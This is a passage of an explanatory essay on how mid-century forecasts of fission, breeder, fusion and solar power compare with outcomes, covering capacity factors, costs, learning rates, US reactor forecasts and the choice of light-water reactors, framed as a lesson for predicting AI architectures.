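# Mid-century forecasts of solar, fission, breeder and fusion power, and what they show about predicting AI architectures

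## The four technologies and how their forecasts can be scored

Between about 1945 and 1980, scientists, governments and economists tried to forecast which new energy source would dominate by the end of the century. The four main candidates were fission reactors, which split heavy atoms; breeder reactors, which are fission reactors that make more usable fuel than they consume; fusion, which joins light atoms; and solar energy, which meant either panels that make electricity or collectors that only make heat. The mid-century forecasts, from about 1945 to 1965, made most of the claims, and later forecasts, from 1966 to 1981, repeated many of them. In 2025 fission supplied about 9% of the world's electricity, and solar supplied nearly as much after growing by 30% in a year. Breeders supplied a very small share, and fusion did not supply any.

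People who build and fund AI systems now face a similar problem, because they have to guess which architecture will win. An architecture is the way a model's parts fit together and the path information takes through them. Whether the energy record can help them depends on what the old forecasters got right and wrong, and judging that requires a little physics, a few units and a scoring rule.

### How each technology produces energy

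A fission reactor produces heat by splitting atomic nuclei, usually those of uranium. When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in an atom's core, hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases two or three more neutrons. Some of those split further nuclei, which keeps the chain reaction going. The fragments heat the fuel, and a coolant carries the heat away to make steam, which drives a turbine and generator, much as in a coal plant. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors also contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. The light-water reactor, the type that most of the world built, uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator.

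Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 over several days, and plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction. Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium this way. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses, usually because its designers leave out the moderator and cool the core with liquid sodium instead of water. It generates electricity from steam in the same way as other reactors.

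Fusion joins nuclei instead of splitting them. Deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, combine into helium and release a fast neutron, whose energy a power plant would capture as heat. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only in a plasma, an extremely hot gas, at around a hundred million degrees. The plasma also has to be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues explain in *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) that the product of temperature, density and confinement time must pass a threshold, and that the main lines of research differ in which of the three they try hardest to increase. Magnetic devices hold a thin plasma for a long time, while laser devices compress a fuel pellet to enormous density for an instant. A laser power plant would have to repeat the shot ten to twenty times a second. Nobody has yet built a commercial-scale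 plant of either kind.

A solar heater, the simplest of the four technologies, produces heat but no electricity. Sunlight passes through glass and warms a dark surface, and the glass slows the escape of heat. Water or air flowing past the surface carries the heat to a tank or into a room.

A photovoltaic (PV) panel turns light directly into electricity. It needs no heat, steam or turbine and has no moving parts. Most panels consist of thin slices of silicon, each with two layers treated with different impurities. An electric field forms where the layers meet. Light striking the silicon knocks electrons loose, and the field pushes them in one direction, producing a current. The same type of cell works in a pocket calculator or a power station.

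### Why a gigawatt is not always a gigawatt

Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts (billions of watts) for large plants. Generation is the energy the plant delivers over a period. A one-gigawatt plant that ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Every plant generates less than its maximum, and the capacity factor is the fraction of that maximum it generates.

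Reactors run day and night, stopping mainly for refuelling and repairs, while solar panels stop every evening. For 2025, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports a capacity factor of 91.1% for American reactors and 24.0% for large American solar plants. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity therefore generated about 8.0 TWh over the year, nearly four times the roughly 2.1 TWh from a gigawatt of solar.

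Worldwide the gap is wider. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), from the industry's trade body, puts the average reactor at 83.7%. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, put new solar plants at 16%. That makes 7.3 TWh against 1.4. (Solar figures are slippery here. Some agencies rate a plant by the direct current its panels can produce, others by the smaller alternating current it can feed to the grid, and the choice shifts the capacity factor.)

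A forecast of nuclear capacity in gigawatts cannot be compared directly with gigawatts of solar, because a gigawatt of solar generates much less electricity in a year. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the annual survey by the research group Ember, reports that the world installed 647 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025 (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). The world's operable reactors had a combined capacity of 400 gigawatts. At a 16% capacity factor, the new panels would generate only about 900 TWh a year, around a third of what the reactors produced.

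Generation is the fairer measure, and these are the figures from Fulghum and colleagues for 2025:

| Source | Generation (TWh) | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10,476 | 33.0% |
| Gas | 6,919 | 21.8% |
| Hydro | 4,437 | 14% |
| Fission | 2,812 | 8.9% |
| Breeder reactors | within the fission figure | well under 1% |
| Solar | 2,778 | 8.7% |
| Wind | 2,715 | 8.5% |
| Fusion | 0 | 0% |

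Oil, bioenergy and other minor sources make up the remaining 5% or so. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives similar figures of 34% for coal, 21% for gas and 17% for wind and solar together. The table excludes solar heaters because they make no electricity, so scoring a forecast about solar-heated houses requires evidence about houses.

The order of fission and solar in the table depends on the source used for nuclear generation. The World Nuclear Association counts 2,702 TWh for the same year, about 4% less than Ember does. By the Association's count, solar had already passed fission.

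### What a plant costs, and what its electricity costs

The overnight cost of a power plant is what it would cost per kilowatt of capacity if builders could finish it instantly and so paid no interest during construction. For plants in the United States, EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives $8,255 per kilowatt for a light-water reactor and $1,484 for a solar plant with panels that track the sun. The reactor costs 5.6 times as much per kilowatt of capacity, but only about 1.5 times as much per kilowatt of average output, which is calculated by dividing each plant's overnight cost by its US capacity factor.

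Interest widens the gap further, because reactors take longer to build. The EIA assumes that a light-water reactor takes six years to build and a solar plant takes two. By the approximation that Böhnlein and colleagues use, financing at 7% adds a little over a fifth to the reactor's cost and about 7% to the solar plant's. A forecaster who estimated the overnight cost perfectly but expected a reactor to take four years when it took ten would still have badly underestimated its final cost.

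The levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, with both discounted so that money and electricity count for less the later they come. Analysts often calculate it for a single typical year. They add fixed upkeep to the share of the capital cost that the owner must recover that year, divide the sum by that year's output, and then add fuel and other running costs per unit of electricity. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) gives the formula in this form.

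As an illustration, take the two overnight costs above and suppose that investors require 7% a year over 30 years. The owner must then recover about 8.1% of the capital each year. For the solar plant that is $120 per kilowatt, plus $24 of upkeep, spread over the 2,102 kilowatt-hours that a kilowatt of panels generates in a year. The result is about $68 per megawatt-hour. The same sum for the reactor gives about $106, before fuel, taxes and construction interest. If investors accept 3% instead, the figures fall to roughly $47 and $76. Nothing about either machine has changed. A mid-century forecast of cheap power therefore had an interest rate buried in it, whether or not the forecaster mentioned one. (LCOE also ignores when the electricity arrives, which is one reason the EIA warns against ranking technologies by LCOE alone.)

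Costs also change as an industry gains experience. The usual summary is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The formula is

cost after d doublings = first cost × (1 − learning rate)^d

Suppose the first unit of a product costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The cost falls to $800 after one doubling, $640 after two, and $512 after three. After ten doublings, when the industry has made 1,024 units, it is $107. Now suppose the learning rate is −10%, so each doubling makes the product more expensive. The cost rises to $1,100, then $1,210, then $1,331, and after ten doublings it is $2,594, about 24 times the cost of the first product. Panel makers can easily reach ten doublings from the first unit, but reactor builders would find it very hard, because the world has completed fewer than 1,024 power reactors in total.

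Estimates of the learning rate that goes into this formula vary widely. Dardour and colleagues estimate a global rate of about 34% for the installed cost of solar plants, but their regional estimates run from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. For fission, Böhnlein and colleagues cite historical rates of 2% to 15%, depending on the country and reactor design, along with evidence of negative rates. Fusion has no observed rate because no plants exist. The published cost studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected imply a rate above 30% for fusion, while a recent survey of experts suggested 8% to 20%. After ten doublings, a product would cost about 3% of its original cost at a 30% learning rate, but 43% at an 8% rate, so this assumption alone can determine whether a fusion plant looks competitive.

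### A rule for scoring forecasts

Most energy forecasts made several claims at once, so a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse to be useful. It helps to score five of the claims separately.

- Possibility: whether the thing can be done at all. The milestone matters, because a laboratory demonstration and a working power plant are different achievements. A forecast that fusion will someday power cities is still open.
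- Timing: when it arrives, measured against the milestone that the forecaster named. "First electricity" and "most electricity" can be half a century apart.
- Cost: the forecast figure against the actual one, after inflation, and like with like. An overnight cost is no test of an LCOE.
- Scale: how much of it people build or use by the stated year.
- Rank: where it stands against its rivals in that year.

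Suppose a forecaster in 1950 expected reactors to feed the grid within ten years and to supply most of the world's electricity by 2000. The forecast would be right about possibility and timing, since reactors began generating electricity in the mid-1950s, but badly wrong about scale and rank. It would get no score for cost, which it did not mention. A single verdict of success or failure would leave out either the errors that would have mattered to an investor or the part that the forecaster understood.

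Scale can be measured as a quantity or a share, and the two can move in opposite directions. Nuclear generation reached a record in 2025, but the World Nuclear Association notes that its share of world electricity has fallen from around 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%, because total supply grew faster. A forecast in terawatt-hours might therefore score well even if the same forecaster's percentage scores badly. Rank needs a margin of error, so when two respectable counts disagree about whether solar or fission is ahead, the two technologies should be scored as tied.

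The year of the test can matter more than any of this. Solar supplied 1.1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 8.7% in 2025. Anyone who predicted in the 1950s that solar panels would be a leading source of power by 2000 was wrong, and the later boom does not change that score. The boom is still worth recording separately, because predicting the right direction but the wrong date is a different kind of mistake from predicting something that still hasn't happened. These scores apply to people's stated forecasts. Testing a forecasting method requires a hindcast, in which the method is applied using only the data available at some past date.

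All of this assumes that the statement was a forecast, and many famous ones were not. A target is an outcome that someone intends to bring about. Thirty-eight countries have signed up to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*, and the World Nuclear Association calculates that this would require construction starts to reach about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s. If the countries fall short, they will have missed a goal, but only those that also said they expected to reach it will have made a failed forecast. Scenarios are not necessarily forecasts either, because they follow from assumptions that their authors may not believe. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) contains eleven scenarios and describes itself as "not a set of predictions".

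An upper bound is a claim about how far something could go. The EIA's model, for example, lets wind and solar supply at most 85% of a region's electricity in a year. That limit is not a forecast of 85%, and only a region that exceeded it would show it to be wrong. Older estimates of how much energy the world's uranium or sunlight could provide are also upper bounds, but later readers easily mistake them for predictions.

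Promises made to win funding are the hardest to handle. They give dates and prices as forecasts do, and the people who make them often know the technology best but also need the money. Some private fusion companies have announced first electricity for the late 2020s or early 2030s, while Böhnlein and colleagues expect that most of the large facilities that would lay the groundwork for an industry will start up only after 2040. Such promises should still be scored, because investors and ministers act on them, but they should not be averaged with forecasts from people with no financial stake. Discounting every insider's number would be too crude. The EIA makes a milder correction, adding 5% to its cost estimate for a new light-water reactor and 10% for a small modular one, because engineers tend to underestimate the cost of the first units of an unproven design. Those additions are small compared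 with past errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite evidence that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

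## Nuclear fission: forecasts of cheap and dominant power

In the 1940s and 1950s, most people who estimated the cost of electricity from fission expected it to be about the same as that of electricity from coal, or somewhat higher. The US government's 1962 forecast of nuclear capacity turned out to be too low. The very large errors came in forecasts made between about 1967 and 1975, after American utilities had ordered dozens of reactors without knowing what a reactor cost.

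### The first cost estimates

In 1946 a group of scientists told Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, that atomic electricity would cost 23% more than electricity from coal at $7 a ton. They assumed a 75,000-kilowatt version of the reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs, and estimated it would cost $25 million, according to TIME's *Science: Peacetime Fission*. That is about $333 per kilowatt.

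The Cowles Commission, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, then made the first comprehensive study of what atomic power would do to the economy. In *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power*, Marschak and Schurr (1950) treated it as another energy source, to be compared with coal and oil on cost. For each industry that might buy it, including aluminium, cement, glass, steel, railways and home heating, their team compared spending on energy with total production costs. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a summary of the work in Harvard Business Review, reports that capital charges are a large part of the cost of atomic electricity and that the uranium or thorium is a small part.

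This limits what even a miraculous fuel can do. Suppose fuel makes up a fifth of the cost of electricity, and a factory spends 5% of its budget on electricity. Free fuel then saves the factory 1%. An aluminium smelter would gain much more and a brickworks much less, but very few businesses would be transformed. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

The Cowles economists also expected the cost of atomic electricity to stay stable over a plant's life, because a reactor's owner pays most of the costs before the plant starts running, while a coal plant's owner faces a new coal price every year. This protects the reactor's owner from high fuel prices, but it also means that a mistake about the construction cost can't be undone later. Their account of the economics was good, and it came several years before the most famous forecast about nuclear power.

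### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the National Association of Science Writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time. In the same passage Strauss predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel by sea and air, and much longer lives.

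People have since argued about whether Strauss meant fission or fusion. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued that he meant fusion. He had named no power source, he enthusiastically supported the Commission's fusion programme, and he could not mention it because it was still secret. The chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a later trade group, repeated the claim in 2003. If true, the claim would help the industry, because the broken promise would then be about fusion, which nobody has yet commercialised.

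The evidence is against the claim that Strauss meant fusion. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, went through Strauss's papers while writing *"Too Cheap to Meter": A History of the Phrase* and found nothing to indicate that he did. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned reactors and the new atomic energy law. Just before the line about unmetered power, Strauss quoted the head of the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division, who expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years. A few days later, a radio interviewer asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He replied that the day of unmetered power might be close and that he hoped to live to see it. When he became free to discuss fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

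So Strauss meant fission, and his forecast failed on cost. But it was an outlier, and is poor evidence of what experts believed in the 1950s. Strauss told his audience that a serious government body ought not to make predictions and that he was making his own. Only months earlier, the Commission had made a far more modest claim to Congress, that reactors might come down to about the cost of conventional plants. The utilities disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel accounted for so little of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. Both were making the same point as the Cowles economists.

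William Laurence, the science reporter of *The New York Times*, drew a narrower prediction from the speech. He expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete. He was not far wrong about fuel. By 1974, nuclear fuel cost at most about a quarter as much as oil per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated, but the rest of the reactor was too expensive.

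### The capacity forecast of 1962

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a "new and hard look" at nuclear power. By then a few dozen reactors of various types were running or under construction in the United States, and none of the large ones could compete with coal. The Commission replied in November with *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). It thought reactors would become competitive by 1968 in areas where fuel was expensive. It forecast about 5,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40,000 by 1980, and it urged more work on breeders as the long-term successor.

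Actual capacity was 7,000 megawatts in 1970 and 51,800 in 1980, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. It exceeded the Commission's forecast by 40% in 1970 and 30% in 1980. A stricter count, which excludes reactors still being tested, gives 5,036 megawatts for the end of 1970, almost exactly what the Commission had forecast.

This is a very good eighteen-year forecast for a technology that had barely left the laboratory. It may be even better when judged by electricity generated instead of capacity. American reactors generated 251 TWh in 1980, running at only 56% of their maximum output. The predicted 40,000 megawatts would have generated 245 TWh at 70%, the figure planners commonly assumed in the 1970s.

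*United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the Commission also looked further ahead, estimating that reactors could generate as much as two-thirds of American electricity by 2000. The actual share was 19.8%. The Commission had cautioned that its estimate was optimistic, so it would be unfair to score it as a central forecast, but it shows how high a share serious people could imagine.

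The good result for 1980 hides a weakness in the method. The Commission studied only nuclear power, but predicting how it would rank among energy sources required assessing the others too. Glenn Seaborg, whom Kennedy had appointed as chairman, wrote in the covering letter that the Commission had not tried to appraise what major research efforts might do for non-nuclear sources. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, complained that the report failed to consider nuclear power in the context of total energy supply and demand.

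The Commission's forecast may also have come true by luck. It expected reactors to win orders as their costs fell, but they won them when two manufacturers cut their prices.

### Fixed-price plants and the rush of orders

By 1962 orders for new reactors had almost stopped. The small demonstration plants cost too much per kilowatt, utilities would not risk building large ones, and the Commission did not want to pay for them. Congress's atomic energy committee then provided $20 million, which helped launch two bigger plants, Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre. Westinghouse built both under turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer designs, builds and licenses the whole plant for a fixed price.

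Even after the subsidy, those two plants cost their owners about $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt without a subsidy. It was the first American reactor that a utility chose only because it expected to save money. The price was well under half of what Baruch's advisers had estimated in 1946, even without adjusting for seventeen years of inflation.

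*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), an economic history written at the California Institute of Technology, describes what followed. Other manufacturers matched the price. Utilities were wary at first and ordered no reactors in 1964 and 7 in 1965, but they ordered 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. General Electric withdrew its fixed-price offer in June 1966, and Westinghouse in practice did the same. Utilities kept ordering reactors, now on ordinary terms that required them to pay for any overrun.

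Utilities paid about $1.25 billion for the thirteen turnkey plants. A later estimate for the Atomic Energy Commission put the true cost at $2.33 billion, so the two companies that built them lost more than $1 billion in total. Oyster Creek was sold for $91 million and cost an estimated $170 million. Montgomery and Quirk call these estimates educated guesses, though letters from executives of the two companies point to about the same total.

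In 1966 and 1967, utilities appear to have based their estimates for ordinary contracts on turnkey quotations, mistaking the price of a reactor for the cost of building it. The Commission's first published estimate, commissioned in 1968, was $135 per kilowatt for a very large plant and assumed no inflation. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that reactors ordered in 1966 would generate electricity for 25% less than coal plants.

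Montgomery and Quirk compared the first estimates with what the plants cost in the end, in dollars per kilowatt and without correcting for inflation:

| Year of order | Average first estimate | Average cost of plants finished by January 1977 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | 125 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 150 | 365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | 155 | 460 | 3.0 |

The table makes the later years look better than they were, because the slowest and most expensive plants were still unfinished. In April 1976 utilities expected the reactors ordered in 1967 to cost $539 per kilowatt on average, up from $148 in January 1968. Even after adjusting for general inflation, the expected cost had more than doubled.

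Reactors take so long to build that better information arrived too late to help utilities. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), commissioned by the US Department of Energy, found that utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale plants started up. In 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest in operation produced 255. The boom in orders lasted from 1963 to 1975, so a utility that waited for several years of operating costs before choosing would have missed most of it.

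Some people saw the problem at the time. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, observed in 1966 that the orders were "based on the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness". General Electric admitted in its annual report, issued in 1967, that commitments made to win customers were hurting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association, who had an obvious interest in the matter, correctly pointed out that turnkey prices therefore understated the cost of nuclear power.

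Montgomery and Quirk are more forgiving, attributing most of the overruns to changes after 1966, such as soaring labour costs and tighter licensing, which neither the manufacturers nor the utilities had foreseen. On the usual account, though, General Electric knowingly sold Oyster Creek at a loss, expecting costs to fall enough for it to break even by the third plant. Montgomery and Quirk also think that buying reactors might have been sensible even at somewhat higher cost than coal, because a utility with both was less exposed to fuel prices and coal plants were becoming more expensive.

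Regulators also let a utility earn a return on the capital it invested and pass reasonable costs on to customers, so an expensive plant could increase its permitted profit. AIER (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, calls this a de facto insurance policy for experimental technology. Montgomery and Quirk made much the same point in 1978, when the utilities were still dealing with the results. Buyers who don't bear the full cost of a mistake have less reason to check the seller's numbers, so the rush of orders was weaker evidence about cost than it appeared at the time.

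The forecasters treated it as strong evidence.

### Forecasts for 1980 and 2000

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, two analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists successive forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980. The last column of the table below shows each forecast divided by the actual capacity that year, 51.8 gigawatts.

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Forecast ÷ actual |
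|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

Forecasts of nuclear capacity in 1980 became much less accurate between 1962 and 1971, even as the date came closer. The 1962 forecast, made with no commercial orders to look at, came within a quarter of the right answer, while the 1971 forecast, made with a full order book, was wrong by a factor of three. Even in December 1974 the Commission's minimum for 1980 was 85 gigawatts, 64% too high, although reactors took so long to build that nearly all those that would run in 1980 were already on order. Forecasters could see from the orders what utilities intended to build, but not how many reactors would be finished, or when.

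The forecasts for 2000 were even less accurate. At the end of 1974, the Commission forecast that the United States would have 850 to 1,400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was 97.9. At a 70% capacity factor, 850 gigawatts would generate about 5,200 TWh a year, over a third more than the roughly 3,800 TWh the country generated from all sources in 2000.

Goodman and Krymm's most likely estimate for world nuclear capacity in 2000 was 3,600 gigawatts, close to 40% of all electrical capacity. The world had about 360 gigawatts at the end of 2002, so their estimate was too high by a factor of ten. They also published a maximum of 5,300 gigawatts, but it shouldn't be scored as a forecast because they called it hypothetical and used it to test whether fuel supplies would suffice.

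Later forecasters quickly lowered the numbers. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the Commission's research in 1975, cut the bottom of the American range from 850 to 625 gigawatts within a year, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In 1979 the GAO, Congress's auditor, produced a scenario of 340 gigawatts in 2000, based on existing orders and the government's expectations before the Three Mile Island accident that March. By about 1980 the IAEA's published world forecast had fallen to between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts. Each of these figures was still about three times the capacity actually built, or more.

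Forecasters overestimated the demand for electricity, which explains a large part of the error. Goodman and Krymm describe how, before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters firmly believed that electricity consumption in industrial countries would keep growing by 7% to 8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7%, consumption would grow more than fivefold in 25 years. American generation only doubled between 1975 and 2000, a little under 3% a year. In 1973, French planners expected France to use 750 TWh in 2000, but it used 430, according to figures compiled by Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power.

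Energy forecasters in general made this mistake, and nuclear specialists were not unusually bad. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared several models from the early 1970s that predicted total American energy use in 2000, and all but one were far too high. The exception was meant to show that a future powered by renewables was possible, not to be a realistic forecast.

But slower growth in demand cannot explain a factor of nine or ten. Nuclear power also won a much smaller share of the market than its forecasters expected, because their reasoning about cost was wrong. In 1974 nuclear fuel looked likely to cost no more than 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour even if uranium ore tripled in price, against 16 mills for oil. At those costs, the fuel savings would repay a reactor's extra construction cost within three or four years, so it seemed that nearly every large new plant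 after 1980 should be nuclear. This argument treated construction costs as roughly known at a time when they were rising rapidly.

Goodman and Krymm listed finance, licensing, construction problems and public opposition as constraints, and they wrote that past forecasts had been "a function of the optimism of the forecaster". They still published a forecast of 3,600 gigawatts. Knowing why earlier forecasts had failed evidently didn't enable them to quantify the same problems in their own.

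American reactor orders collapsed while their article was in print. In 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled 16 reactors and ordered 7. The U.S. Energy Information Administration counts 259 reactors ordered in the United States up to 2011. Of these, 104 were operable that year and 28 had closed, so nearly half had never run.

### What reactors have cost since

In the United States, each generation of plants cost more than the one before. Excluding the fixed-price plants, the average cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 136% between 1972 and 1976, while general prices rose by 34% and construction prices by 49%. Plants of the mid-1980s cost about $2,225 per kilowatt in 1979 dollars. Forecasts made in the mid-1960s had predicted about $290 in the same dollars, and those made in 1973 and 1974 about $680. Gillespie and colleagues call the pattern a "reverse learning curve" and find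 that it held throughout the period of commercial building.

Although the industry did not learn to build new reactors more cheaply, owners learned to get more power from the plants they had. American reactors ran at 56% of capacity in 1980, below the 70% that planners had assumed, and at 88% in 2000. Generation tripled over those twenty years, while capacity slightly less than doubled.

Researchers disagree about whether the rise in construction costs was limited to the United States. Arnulf Grubler argued in 2010 that real costs had also risen in France, even though it had one state utility, standard designs and a steady building programme. Those conditions should have favoured learning by doing, so if it failed to lower costs there, it seemed unlikely to do so elsewhere. Grubler had to reconstruct some of the costs from indirect evidence, and the fuller accounts that the French national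 audit office published in 2012 suggested a smaller increase.

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They concluded that the American experience was not typical, because costs had risen more gently in several other countries and had fallen in South Korea. Grubler, Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman replied that overnight cost was the wrong measure, because it omits interest during construction and so leaves out much of the added cost of delays. They also objected to including early experimental and demonstration reactors, which were small and expensive and so make costs appear to fall at the start of a country's programme.

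Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that South Korean costs didn't fall. Costs appear to have risen steeply in the United States, risen less in France, and fallen in at least one country that kept building similar plants. The data also left out China, which has built more reactors than any other country in recent years. The dispute matters less for scoring the old forecasts, because most of them concerned American plants, and nobody disputes that American costs rose.

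Recent Western projects have also cost more and taken longer than forecast. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected to spend about $14 billion and to start them in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. The French utility EDF approved Hinkley Point C, a pair of reactors in England, in 2016 at £18 billion in 2015 prices, with first power due in 2025. By January 2024, EDF estimated the cost at £31 billion to £35 billion in the same prices and expected first power in 2029 at the earliest.

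Reactors are still being built, mostly elsewhere. *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025), from the Spanish industry association Foro Nuclear, reports that at the end of 2024 the world had 417 reactors in operation, with a capacity of 377 gigawatts, and another 62 under construction, with about 64 gigawatts. The IAEA's projections for 2050 range from about 50% above 2024 capacity to 992 gigawatts. Even the highest is below the 1,050 gigawatts that the Atomic Energy Commission forecast in December 1974 as the world's minimum for 1990.

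Forecasters have also underestimated nuclear power. The International Energy Agency's outlook published in 2000 projected only 323 gigawatts of world nuclear capacity in 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, but actual capacity was substantially higher. The 2025 edition projects 728 or 784 gigawatts in 2050, depending on the scenario. Capacity has barely grown in the last 25 years and would have to roughly double by 2050 to reach either figure.

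## Which reactor design would win

Most forecasts of nuclear capacity did not distinguish between reactor designs. But in the mid-1950s engineers knew of many ways to build a reactor and disagreed about which would make the cheapest electricity. The light-water reactor won and now provides roughly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity. It comes in two versions. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core liquid, and it heats water in a separate loop to make steam. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

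### Five experiments in five years

In 1954 the United States had no viable civilian reactor project. Holl and colleagues describe how Congress's atomic energy committee insisted on a plan, and the Atomic Energy Commission proposed five experiments over five years, each of a different reactor design. One used heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen.

| Design | How it worked | What became of it |
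|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | Liquid water slowed the neutrons and carried the heat | The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania ran from 1957 to 1982 |
| Boiling water | Steam from the core drove the turbine | A small plant near Chicago started in 1956, and General Electric sold larger ones |
| Sodium-graphite | Graphite slowed the neutrons and liquid sodium carried the heat | Some fuel melted in the California experiment in 1959; a larger plant in Nebraska closed in 1964 after about two years |
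| Homogeneous | The fuel was dissolved in heavy water and flowed through the core | A hole formed in the core vessel at Oak Ridge, and work stopped in 1961 |
| Fast breeder | Liquid sodium cooled a core with no moderator | An experimental reactor in Idaho ran until 1994 |

The designs that lost had advantages. Sodium can get much hotter than water without high pressure, and a hotter plant turns more of its heat into electricity. A homogeneous reactor needs no factory to make solid fuel rods, and its operators can clean the fuel while it runs. A breeder gets much more energy from the same amount of uranium. The boiling-water reactor looked simpler than the pressurized one, but engineers worried that boiling would make the chain reaction unstable. Tests in 1953 showed that steam bubbles tended to shut the reaction down.

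None of the five designs was likely to supply much civilian power within the decade. The Commission spent the most on the pressurized-water design because it was the quickest and surest way to get a full-scale plant, although critics pointed out that such a plant had no chance of making electricity at a competitive price.

Utilities did not agree on a design either. When the Commission offered to help private companies build demonstration plants, it received four proposals, one for each design except the homogeneous reactor. It first approved the boiling-water plant and the breeder, and put off the pressurized-water plant. A forecaster looking only at these proposals would have had no reason to favour light water over sodium.

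### From submarines to Shippingport

The US Navy gave light-water reactors their lead. A submarine reactor has to be compact and repairable at sea. Admiral Hyman Rickover's group tested a pressurized-water prototype on land in 1953, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*. Sodium reacts violently with water, and after leaks in the steam system the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

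These reasons had little to do with the cost of electricity on land. Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge, an early advocate of water-cooled reactors, later wrote that the Navy had wanted the pressurized-water reactor because it was compact and simple, not because it was cheap or especially safe.

The Shippingport reactor began as a project to power an aircraft carrier. The Eisenhower administration cancelled the carrier reactor as too expensive, and the Commission decided to remove its naval features and turn it into a power station. Westinghouse had already started work on it, and the Commission put Rickover in charge. The Commission told Congress that an offer from the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh was almost too good to believe. The company would provide the site and the turbine, run the plant, pay part of the reactor's cost and buy the power at a generous price.

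The plant's electricity cost several times as much as coal power, but Westinghouse and its suppliers learned how to make the vessels, pumps and fuel for a civilian reactor by building it. The Commission had a lot of money for such projects. According to Gillespie and colleagues, it accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s, and it spent around 40% of its research money on power reactors.

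By 1974, four of the five American reactor manufacturers sold light-water designs (Clement, *Comparative Evaluation of Solar, Fission, Fusion, and Fossil Energy Resources*, 1974). The fifth, Gulf General Atomic, sold a reactor that used graphite to slow the neutrons and helium gas to carry the heat.

### Britain and Canada choose differently

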